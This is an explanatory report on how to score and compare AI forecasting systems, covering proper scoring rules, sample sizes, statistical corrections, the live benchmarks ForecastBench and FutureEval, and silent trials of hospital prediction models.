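The honest forecast of 50% has the best expected score. But in a long enough series it almost always comes second, because one of the gamblers has guessed the secret toss correctly. In the earlier gamble on a presidential election, the election corresponds to the secret toss. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current language models gamble like this deliberately, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other. But the same effect can occur unintentionally. If 40 systems with different biases enter a benchmark, part of the top system's lead will probably come from a bias that happened to match that year's events.

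Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best in every case if it picks the winner without any randomness. They propose a lottery in which each of *n* contestants starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. That chance goes up or down by 1/*n* times the gap between the contestant's score and the average of the others' scores. The score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In the example of 80% and 90%, the forecaster who believes 80% has an expected 50.5% chance of winning under this lottery by being honest and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

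With a single lottery, honest forecasting improves a contestant's chance of winning only slightly, and the prize is awarded almost at random. With 30 contestants, nobody's chance can exceed 1 in 15. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which identifies the best forecaster in the long run. This version is guaranteed to encourage honesty only if the questions are independent, so the guarantee does not cover the gamble on an election.

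Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant contest that has used such lotteries, and they attribute this partly to organisers' dislike of leaving the result to chance. Their own method scores each contestant against a blend of the other contestants' forecasts, with more weight on those who turned out to be accurate. A contestant who gave 6% to an event with a 5% chance therefore loses little if it happens. On real forecasting data, the method's scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. But the researchers could not fully analyse its incentives, and it could penalise a system for using information that everyone else had missed.

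A ministry that buys whichever system tops a table is in effect running a contest. It could instead accept any system that beats a baseline by a stated margin, or pay vendors according to their scores. If it must pick one winner, it could score systems over several separate periods with fresh forecast dates, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, so that a gambler would have to guess right repeatedly.

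Scoring rules can also reward misreported probabilities when there is no prize. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the time-averaged Brier score that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was using in 2021. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of resigning in the next two weeks and will otherwise certainly stay for the year. If the leader resigns, the question closes and the average covers only those two weeks. If not, the average covers the whole year, and correct forecasts of zero in the remaining weeks dilute the error from the first two. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks instead of 10%. The site could fix this by always averaging over the full planned year and counting the days after an early resignation as free of error.

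### When the recorded outcome is wrong

If some questions in a prediction record are settled wrongly, forecasters score best by predicting what the judges will record, not what will happen. Suppose the judges get 5% of outcomes wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no. An event with a true chance of 1% then has a 5.9% chance of being recorded as a yes, so 5.9% is the best forecast under any strictly proper score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports 1% has an expected score only about 4% worse than one who reports 5.9%. Under the log score it is about 25% worse, because each false yes carries a penalty of 4.6. A forecaster who correctly gave an event no chance would get an infinite penalty under the log score if the judges wrongly recorded a yes.

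Paleka and colleagues work out the best response to judging errors for a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If judges record the wrong outcome for a fraction *e* of the questions, a forecaster who otherwise reports true probabilities gets the best log score by keeping every forecast between 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*) and 1/(1 + 2*e*). With 5% errors, the limits are about 9% and 91%. The average score improves only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.545 (lower is better), but the gain would be larger on a set full of near-certain questions. An error rate of 5% is realistic, since it is close to Bosse and colleagues' estimate for their automated method.

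The institution still needs the random manual check, because rechecking only the entries with enormous log scores would be as one-sided as hearing only the vendor's appeals. It can limit the remaining damage by announcing in advance that it will treat every forecast below 1% as 1% and every forecast above 99% as 99%. However, the record will then no longer show the difference between a system that gives a disaster one chance in 100 and one that gives it one in 10,000.

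### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what the institution will do with the result.

| Purpose | Main score |
|---|---|
| Comparing systems on the same yes-or-no questions, with no particular decision in mind | Brier score, minus the baseline's |
| Deciding whether to act at a known threshold | Total cost of errors at that threshold |
| Warning of rare disasters | Log score on those questions alone, with limits such as 1% and 99% |
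| Forecasting a quantity | Continuous ranked probability score |
| Finding out how to improve a system | Calibration error and discrimination, reported separately |

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because each can miss something that another shows. An institution can publish all three, but before the first forecast it should name the one it will use to judge systems. Otherwise a vendor can advertise whichever score puts its system first.

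## How many settled forecasts a verdict needs

A system can have the best score by luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. If every event has a 50% chance of happening, the worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of getting the better score after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400. Being 10 points off every time worsens the average Brier score by only 0.01, and competing AI systems are often closer than that. On FutureSearch's autumn 2026 table of nine systems, all but one of the gaps between adjacent systems are smaller than 0.01.

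### Comparing scores question by question

To compare two systems, an institution should give both the same questions at the same time, subtract one score from the other on each question, and average the differences. This removes most of the noise from some questions being harder than others. Suppose one system beats another by 0.01 on each of 100 questions, while each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each average then has a 95% interval of about ±0.04, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. But the difference is the same on every question, so there is no doubt about which system did better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, uses paired differences for this reason.

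Pairing also matters with real data. The paired gap between FutureSearch's own system and Claude Opus 5 is 0.005, and a gap that large would arise less than once in 1,000 times if the systems were equally good. FutureSearch's table gives them separate intervals of 0.109 to 0.123 and 0.113 to 0.128, respectively, and someone comparing only those might call it a tie because they overlap.

An institution with only one system can pair it with the baseline instead.

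### Calculating the number of questions

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the paired differences and *n* the number of questions. The average difference then has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. By the usual convention, a lead counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no true gap. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck will push the observed gap below the threshold half the time. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *n* gives

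*n* ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*)².

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version for language model tests.

FutureSearch published an earlier comparison in which its system led the strongest single-model agent by 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003 on 1,810 paired questions. Dividing 0.003 by 1.96 and multiplying by √1,810 gives an *s* of about 0.065.

| True gap in score | Independent questions needed |
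|---|---|
| 0.010 | about 330 |
| 0.005 | about 1,300 |
| 0.002 | about 8,300 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. With only 64 questions, the interval would be about ±0.016. A small record can also exaggerate the gap. If the true gap is 0.005, a lead on 64 questions is significant only if luck has inflated it to at least three times its true size.

Most pairs of systems need more questions than this, because *s* depends on how far apart their forecasts are. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that if an event has a true probability *q*, and two forecasts for it differ by *g*, the difference in their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 2*g*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). For even-chance events this is *g*. Assuming forecasts that differ from the market's by 15 percentage points, they calculate that detecting a gap of 0.010 takes 1,392 forecasts, even with a one-sided test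 that looks only for an improvement. They also simulated three agents whose forecasts drew on the true probabilities. After about 350 forecasts, all three led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was significant.

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, found a gap of 0.012 (interval 0.002 to 0.021) between agents built on Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,417 questions. This implies an *s* of about 0.18, at which detecting a gap of 0.010 takes roughly 2,500 questions instead of 330. Other pairs in the paper imply values of *s* from about 0.085 to 0.20. FutureSearch's own system probably had a small *s* against Opus 5 because it combines several agents' forecasts, including some from Opus 5. In the same table, the 0.005 gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol is not significant.

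An institution can estimate *s* from a pilot of perhaps 100 questions and use it to choose the size of the full record. Running each system several times per question and averaging its scores reduces the randomness from its answers, but not from the outcomes.

### When one event settles many questions

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but one election may determine the answers to most of a ministry's questions about a country's budget, trade and border policy.

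Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between the score differences of two questions in the same group. If a record has 300 questions in groups of ten and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The record then carries only as much information as 300/2.8, or about 107, independent questions.

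Adding questions to a group soon stops helping. With *ρ* = 0.2, a group of any size is worth at most five independent questions. The 121 questions about Gaza diplomacy in Bosse and colleagues' set would be worth just under five.

The correction can be large even in ordinary tests. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test carried about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, the tester needs four times as many questions as planned.

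The remedy is to group related forecasts before the outcomes are known and treat each group as one unit when calculating the interval. FutureSearch's method resamples individual questions, so its ±0.003 interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Seven daily forecasts for one hospital patient form one group. An epidemic can link every patient on the ward, so thousands of forecasts from one winter may reveal little about the next. Five runs of a model on the same 100 questions still count as only 100 questions.

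### Rare events

For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of forecasts. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each case, and one system correctly reports 1% while another always reports zero. A record of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing no disasters. If it contains none, the system that always reports zero leads by 0.0001 on every question. Because the differences are identical, the calculated *s* is zero and the lead looks certain, even though the leading system is wrong. Resampling the record can't reveal the problem because it contains no disasters to draw.

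Checking small probabilities takes a lot of data. If a system gives 1% to events that happen 2% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 1,000 forecasts, only about 20 of them for events that happen, to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

### Testing many systems at once

Nine systems form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, a tester who compared every pair at the 5% level would expect about two significant differences by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for each of the 36 is about 0.14%. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, tests the strongest result against that threshold, the next against 5% divided by 35, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every pair, including any the user might not want to report.

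In FutureSearch's table, 29 of the 36 differences are significant before correction. At least 26 would remain significant under either correction method, and two definitely would not. Smaller records leave fewer significant differences. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ten pairs of systems on 94 questions. For three pairs, resampling gave intervals that excluded zero, but a standard paired test found no significant difference, and none of the ten differences was significant after the Bonferroni correction.

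Choosing the top system from a large field is even riskier. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Weaker forecasters' errors were more scattered, and with so many contestants, someone's errors happened to be in the direction of the actual outcome on most questions.

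In simulations where nobody was very accurate, the better forecasters won more often. Aldous concedes that the model treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. The simulations are still a good reason to use one record only to shortlist systems, and then to compare those systems on new questions. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting contest in the mathematics department at York by 0.002 over 64 matches, and he attributes his win to luck.

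### Stopping when ahead

A vendor that checks the record every week and claims success at the first significant lead has many chances to find one by luck. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) gives the risk of a false positive from repeated tests at the 5% level when there is no true difference.

| Number of looks | Risk of a false result |
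|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

With unlimited looks, a false result is certain to turn up eventually.

The main example comes from medicine. Four trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest together suggested a 17% reduction in deaths, just at the threshold of statistical significance. International guidelines recommended cooling for ten years, and during that time nobody ran another trial comparing cooling with no cooling. When researchers added a fifth trial, which compared cooling to 33°C with cooling to 36°C, the benefit was no longer significant.

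The simplest protection is to fix the number of questions in advance and test once. If an institution may need to stop early, perhaps because one system could be harming patients, it can set a much stricter threshold for the early looks. The statistician Richard Peto suggested 0.1% for each of four early looks and 5% at the end, which keeps the total risk of a false positive to at most 5.4%.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* offers a method for checking results continuously as they come in. It replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that have a 95% chance of all being right. The paper applies this method to forecasts of 25,165 baseball games from the website FiveThirtyEight and from Las Vegas betting odds. The sequence shows the betting odds ahead on average from about the 10,000th game. Because the intervals are wider, a clear answer takes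 longer than it would with a single planned test.

### "Not distinguishable" and "equal"

A small record will show no significant gap between almost any two competent systems, so this result doesn't mean they are equally good. With 64 questions and an *s* of 0.065, a comparison could find no significant difference even if one system were better by 0.015.

To show that two systems are practically equal, an institution should first decide the largest gap that it would be willing to ignore, called the equivalence margin. It can then call them equivalent only if the whole interval for the gap lies within that margin. (Testers often use a 90% interval here, because this amounts to a separate 5% test at each end.)

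FutureSearch reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005 on about 1,900 questions, and calls this a statistical tie. Its published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly ±0.005 around that gap. An institution that considers differences smaller than 0.010 unimportant could therefore treat the two as equivalent and buy the cheaper one, but with a threshold of 0.002 it could not tell whether they were equivalent.

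Showing that two systems are equivalent to within a given margin takes slightly more data than finding a gap of that size. If two systems really are equal and *s* is 0.065, it takes about 1,450 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 0.005 of each other. A hospital that only wants to know whether a cheaper system is no worse than its current one needs fewer questions, because it has to check only one end of the interval.

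### What a record of each size can support

A ward that makes one forecast a day for each of its 40 patients collects 5,000 forecasts in about four months, though many will concern the same patients. A ministry that settles 100 questions a year needs five years to reach 500, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* notes that the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament for human forecasters, settled only about 500 questions in four years, which is one reason the company uses replays. A ministry's record can therefore be enough to identify a bad system or confirm a large improvement, but it probably won't be enough to rank systems of similar accuracy.

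In the table below, the lower figure for each gap assumes an *s* of 0.065 and the higher figure an *s* of 0.20.

| | 50 forecasts | 500 forecasts | 5,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in Brier score that the record has an 80% chance of detecting, if questions are independent | 0.026 to 0.079 | 0.008 to 0.025 | 0.003 to 0.008 |
| The same, with questions in groups of ten and *ρ* = 0.2 | 0.043 to 0.13 | 0.014 to 0.042 | 0.004 to 0.013 |
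| Margin of error when checking calibration at 70%, if a tenth of the forecasts are at that level | about ±40 points | ±13 points | ±4 points |
| If a feared event never happened, the highest rate that the record cannot rule out | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Verdict it can support | The system is far worse or far better than the baseline | One system is clearly better than another | Which of two close rivals is better, if the questions cover many unrelated events |

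## What live forecasting benchmarks have measured

Two public benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, have collected enough live forecasts to compare AI systems with the best human forecasters. Both use questions whose outcomes are unknown when the systems answer. Their 2026 results showed no reliable difference in performance between the best AI systems and top human forecasters, though people disagree about what the ForecastBench result means.

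### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period will exceed their average for the previous year. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

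For each dataset question, the forecaster receives the current value of the series. For each market question on the main leaderboard, it receives the market price (or the crowd's forecast) from about ten days before forecasts are due. Developers can enter any system on the main leaderboard, including one that searches the web or combines several models. A separate baseline leaderboard tests plain models without tools or prices.

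New systems join the main leaderboard after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate of accuracy requires about 50 days of predictions. A preliminary leaderboard gives results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions.

Because systems join at different times and answer different questions, the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the system's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Lower scores are better. Suppose the price was 60%, a system said 70%, and the event happened. The system's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.07. If the event had not happened, the adjusted score would have been +0.13. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of every question and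 the skill of every forecaster.

The leaderboard then converts the result to a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, a post by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100 and constant forecasts of 50% score 50. The index is not strictly proper, although the post described it that way. When a reader pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged it and said that the ranking was unaffected.

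### The July 2026 parity claim

In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Kučinskas and colleagues later projected May 2027.

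In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the news it finds, and combines forecasts from several models. A one-sided test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the observed gap. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

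None of these p-values shows that the systems are equal to superforecasters. The institute cautioned that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that rankings may shift as more questions settle, and that its human forecasts date from 2024. It called the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the humans had barely competed. They forecast only once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment points to experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company also objected that the comparison is extrapolated, because today's AI systems answer entirely different questions from those the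 superforecasters answered.

Both objections are sound. Bastani and colleagues had already conceded the second, noting that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters. But neither objection shows that superforecasters are still ahead. Working in teams might improve their forecasts enough to restore their lead, or the best systems might now be better than even the teams. Finding out requires people and machines to forecast the same questions at the same time. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have announced results by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans, but his ForecastBench evidence was still the July post.

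### Whether the systems improve on the market price

Good Judgment also complains that the systems may be copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found this themselves in 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying works because prices are usually accurate, but it is little evidence of the model's own forecasting ability. The original scoring encouraged copying because, as ForecastBench (2025) explains, it scored forecasts on open market questions against the crowd's latest forecast until the questions settled.

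*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), written under a pseudonym and published with its code, is the fullest analysis of the problem. It covers 423,396 forecasts by 572 entries on settled market questions. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to get an interval for the entry's adjusted score. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for running 527 tests, which aims to keep false results to 5% of those declared significant, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

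Dominus describes these 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but that seems slightly unfair. The adjusted scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price shown. On 3,175 questions where both are known, the later price scored 0.0767 and the shown price 0.0843. An entry that always copied the shown price would therefore trail the later one by about 0.008, and could be among the 442. Dominus also calculated that such an entry would get a Brier Index of 70.93. Of 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no higher. This count includes no test of significance, but it is probably the fairer one.

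Two entries beat even the fresher price before the correction for multiple tests:

| Entry | Lead over the fresher price (Brier score) | p-value | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.022 | 0.004 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.017 | 0.017 | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | −0.008 | n/a | 70.9 |

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi need no correction because other people had named them before the analysis began. This is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi. People were talking about Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so luck may already have played a part in its selection.

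Including the price in the prompt raised the typical Brier Index of the institute's own plain models from 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 68.1. Using the price unchanged scored 70.93, so on average the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse. These models had no web search, so a good system without the price would probably score much higher than 51.5.

It is harder to tell whether the leading systems copy market prices. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus warns that this doesn't show how the system arrived at its forecasts. About half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would forecast close to the market price on those. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that "the current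 market price of 36% is about right".

Some evidence, most of it from the company Good Judgment, suggests that people can improve on a market. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 races the day before the November election. The superforecasters did better, scoring 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101, assuming that the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. But the races were hardly independent. The superforecasters gave Democrats higher chances than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won, so one national swing could account for much of the lead.

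Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* replay of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The AI's explanations cited market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the market-implied probability of a cut was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%, while superforecasters correctly stayed at 100%.

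An official who wants to know whether the Federal Reserve will cut rates can look up the market price for free, so an AI that matches it adds convenience at most. It is more useful to know how well the AI forecasts where no market exists, which is the case for nearly everything a ministry or hospital asks. The market half of ForecastBench doesn't measure this, because every entry on the main leaderboard is allowed to start from a market price.

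Index scores published at different dates are also not directly comparable. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had been fixed for two years. The index includes the average difficulty of all market questions, and newer questions had made the pool harder. Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on this measure in late June, but comparing its August score of 76.6 with their April score would wrongly suggest that it was still well behind. Dominus recommends quoting the lead over the market instead, since it doesn't drift in this way.

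### Bots against professionals on FutureEval

FutureEval avoids the worst of these problems by testing people and machines on the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 tournament, which Metaculus ran from January to April, 173 bots (automated forecasting systems) answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus selected the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not be selected for lucky answers on the shared ones. It then combined the forecasts within each group of ten and compared the two groups.

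The head-to-head score is based on the log score. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability for it. Zero means the teams did equally well. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave 49%, the bots score about −20.

Metaculus gives the intervals for the earlier seasons, and the latest result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

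| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, and then most of the gap disappeared. A change in the questions may explain part of the gap's earlier widening. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus notes that the Pros' lead tended to be larger on the numeric and multiple-choice questions added in 2025. It can't explain the bots' later gains, because the spring 2026 tournament included all three types. In that tournament, the bots led by 3.47 points on numeric questions,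 of which there were only 21.

The summer gap looks smaller than the spring one but is measured less precisely. Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so the gap is about 0.08 standard errors from zero. One standard error is therefore about 3.2 points, and the data are compatible with a six-point lead for either side. In the earlier example, if the Pros gave 60% to what happened, the bots' typical forecast could be anywhere from about 56% to 64%. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784).

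Humans did better in the individual rankings, where nine of the ten Pros beat every bot on the shared questions in spring and four did in summer. The spring ranking used total points, which penalised bots for skipping questions. One bot answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, although its average score per question was as high as some of the leading Pros'. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots undid the gain, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An institution that wants to combine AI forecasts should probably use only a few good systems.

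Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. He works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring cup, but he is cautious about these standings and likens them to exhibition results.

The two benchmarks suggest that the best AI forecasters are not far behind the best people. Alexander's claim that they equal or beat top humans goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the Pro team still leads narrowly on FutureEval, and the benchmark's summer interval is too wide to rule out a real advantage for either side.

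### Prophet Arena, FutureX, trading and sport

Other live tests have no regular panel of human experts and measure different abilities. Prophet Arena, built by researchers at the University of Chicago, takes its questions from the betting exchange Kalshi and compares models with the market. FutureX, which researchers at ByteDance and several universities launched in 2025, gathers new questions from many websites and asks AI agents for answers instead of probabilities. For Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in autumn 2025 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives.

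| Test | What the systems do | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Give probabilities for yes-or-no questions from data series and markets | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | 39 superforecasters, once, in July 2024 |
| FutureEval | Forecast yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions | Head-to-head log score | Ten Pros on shared questions |
| Prophet Arena | Give probabilities for events on Kalshi | Brier score and return from simulated bets | The market price |
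| FutureX | Choose an option or name an answer or number | How close the answer is | No regular panel |
| Alpha Arena | Buy and sell | Profit or loss | None |

Scoring models by their betting returns solves the copying problem, because a model that agrees with the market price has nothing to bet on, but it can hide large differences in accuracy. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and a market price of 60%. If one model forecasts 61%, another forecasts 95%, and both bet the same amount on the event, they have the same expected return of about 17%, although the second forecast is much further from the true chance. A doctor or an official who needs the probability itself would learn little from these returns.

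Trading results are noisier still, since profit also depends on bet size, borrowing, fees and which way prices happened to move. Two of the six models made money in Alpha Arena's first season, but the season lasted about two weeks, which is far too short to separate skill from a lucky run in one market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes start-up founders' accounts of their trading profits, but founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it.

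FutureX is a reasonable test of research skill, since an agent has to find and interpret current information. It doesn't test calibration, because its scoring, like plain accuracy, doesn't account for how confident a system was. An embassy deciding whether to evacuate needs to know whether the chance of a coup is 2% or 20%, but under this kind of scoring both count as a prediction that there won't be one.

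Sport is useful for testing because matches are decided within hours and bookmakers' odds provide a demanding baseline. *AI World Cup 2026* tested football predictions, and Prophet Arena has a sports category in which Foresight-32B, a fairly small model that its developers trained on past forecasting questions, has reached first place. But a tournament is a small sample. The 2026 World Cup had 104 matches, so even two systems with very similar forecasts would have to differ by nearly 0.02 in Brier score for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Skill at football also may not carry over to a ministry's questions, because teams play under fixed rules and have long statistical records.

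### From benchmark questions to advice

The questions scored so far in all these tests settled quickly. FutureEval's spring questions all settled between January and May. ForecastBench also asks about distant events, but only 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 had settled and entered their score by August 2026. These results are therefore only weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

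The benchmarks also use public questions and public information. Accurately forecasting the number of avian flu cases in the United States is no evidence that a system can tell which patient on a ward is developing sepsis. That depends on blood pressure readings, laboratory results and nurses' notes, which forecasting tournaments don't supply. Intelligence analysts work with secret reports and must decide how far to trust the informants behind them, which a bot that searches news sites never has to do. The results are most relevant to advice on elections, economic statistics and international events, where an adviser would rely on much the same public information.

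Officials may not be using the systems that lead the Metaculus leaderboard. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which give a standard prompt and a news summary to a commercial model. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten, and only one reached the top 20. The leading entries do much more research and combine several models or runs. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasters. A ministry that types its questions into a chatbot may therefore get worse forecasts than Cassi's.

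Advice also usually concerns what will happen if the institution acts, but the benchmarks rarely include such conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. De Neufville adds that it is hard for decision-makers to use a single probability if they don't know why the event is likely and what would make it less so.

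A good average can also hide a subject where forecasters fail together, and Alexander gives AI progress as an example. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at only 5%, and AI then solved one. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year. An official planning for AI could not have seen this weakness in a system's strong overall score, but could have seen it in the system's score on AI questions alone, provided the ledger had enough settled questions on the subject.

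## Prospective records in medicine

A hospital can keep its own prospective record to find out whether a system will spot sepsis on a particular ward, which forecasting tournaments can't show. The medical version of such a record is the silent trial, which stores the system's forecasts for current patients but hides them from staff.

### How a silent trial works

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group. Epic Systems builds the model into its patient-record software. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software stored the scores without showing them to doctors or nurses. The researchers kept the same version and settings throughout.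 They had trained the model on patients from early 2023, none of whom were in the test.

The researchers identified sepsis cases by running a computer query over the records of 198,494 hospital visits, then checked the query by reading only 35 randomly chosen records. Even if all 35 were right, the query could still be wrong about 8% of the time. The scores also aren't probabilities, which a ledger needs. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital that wants a Brier score first has to work out from earlier patients how often people with each score developed sepsis.

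Outcomes are harder to confirm when the diagnosis depends on a doctor's decision. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants' ultrasound scans. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgment and patients' preferences. Joshi and colleagues report that the trial still exposed a loss of accuracy, which came from differences in the children's ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format.

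Great Ormond Street Hospital in London saw a similar drop in accuracy. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, trained a model to predict whether a child with a heart condition would stay in hospital for more than three days. It was right for 88% of patients in a retrospective test, but for only 78% of 1,052 admissions during six months of silent running. Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the earlier test. That seems generous, because the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled.

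Hospitals have no agreed rules for running silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 described a silent trial that met its criteria. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer reported checking the output against patients' actual conditions. The articles also used different names for the practice.

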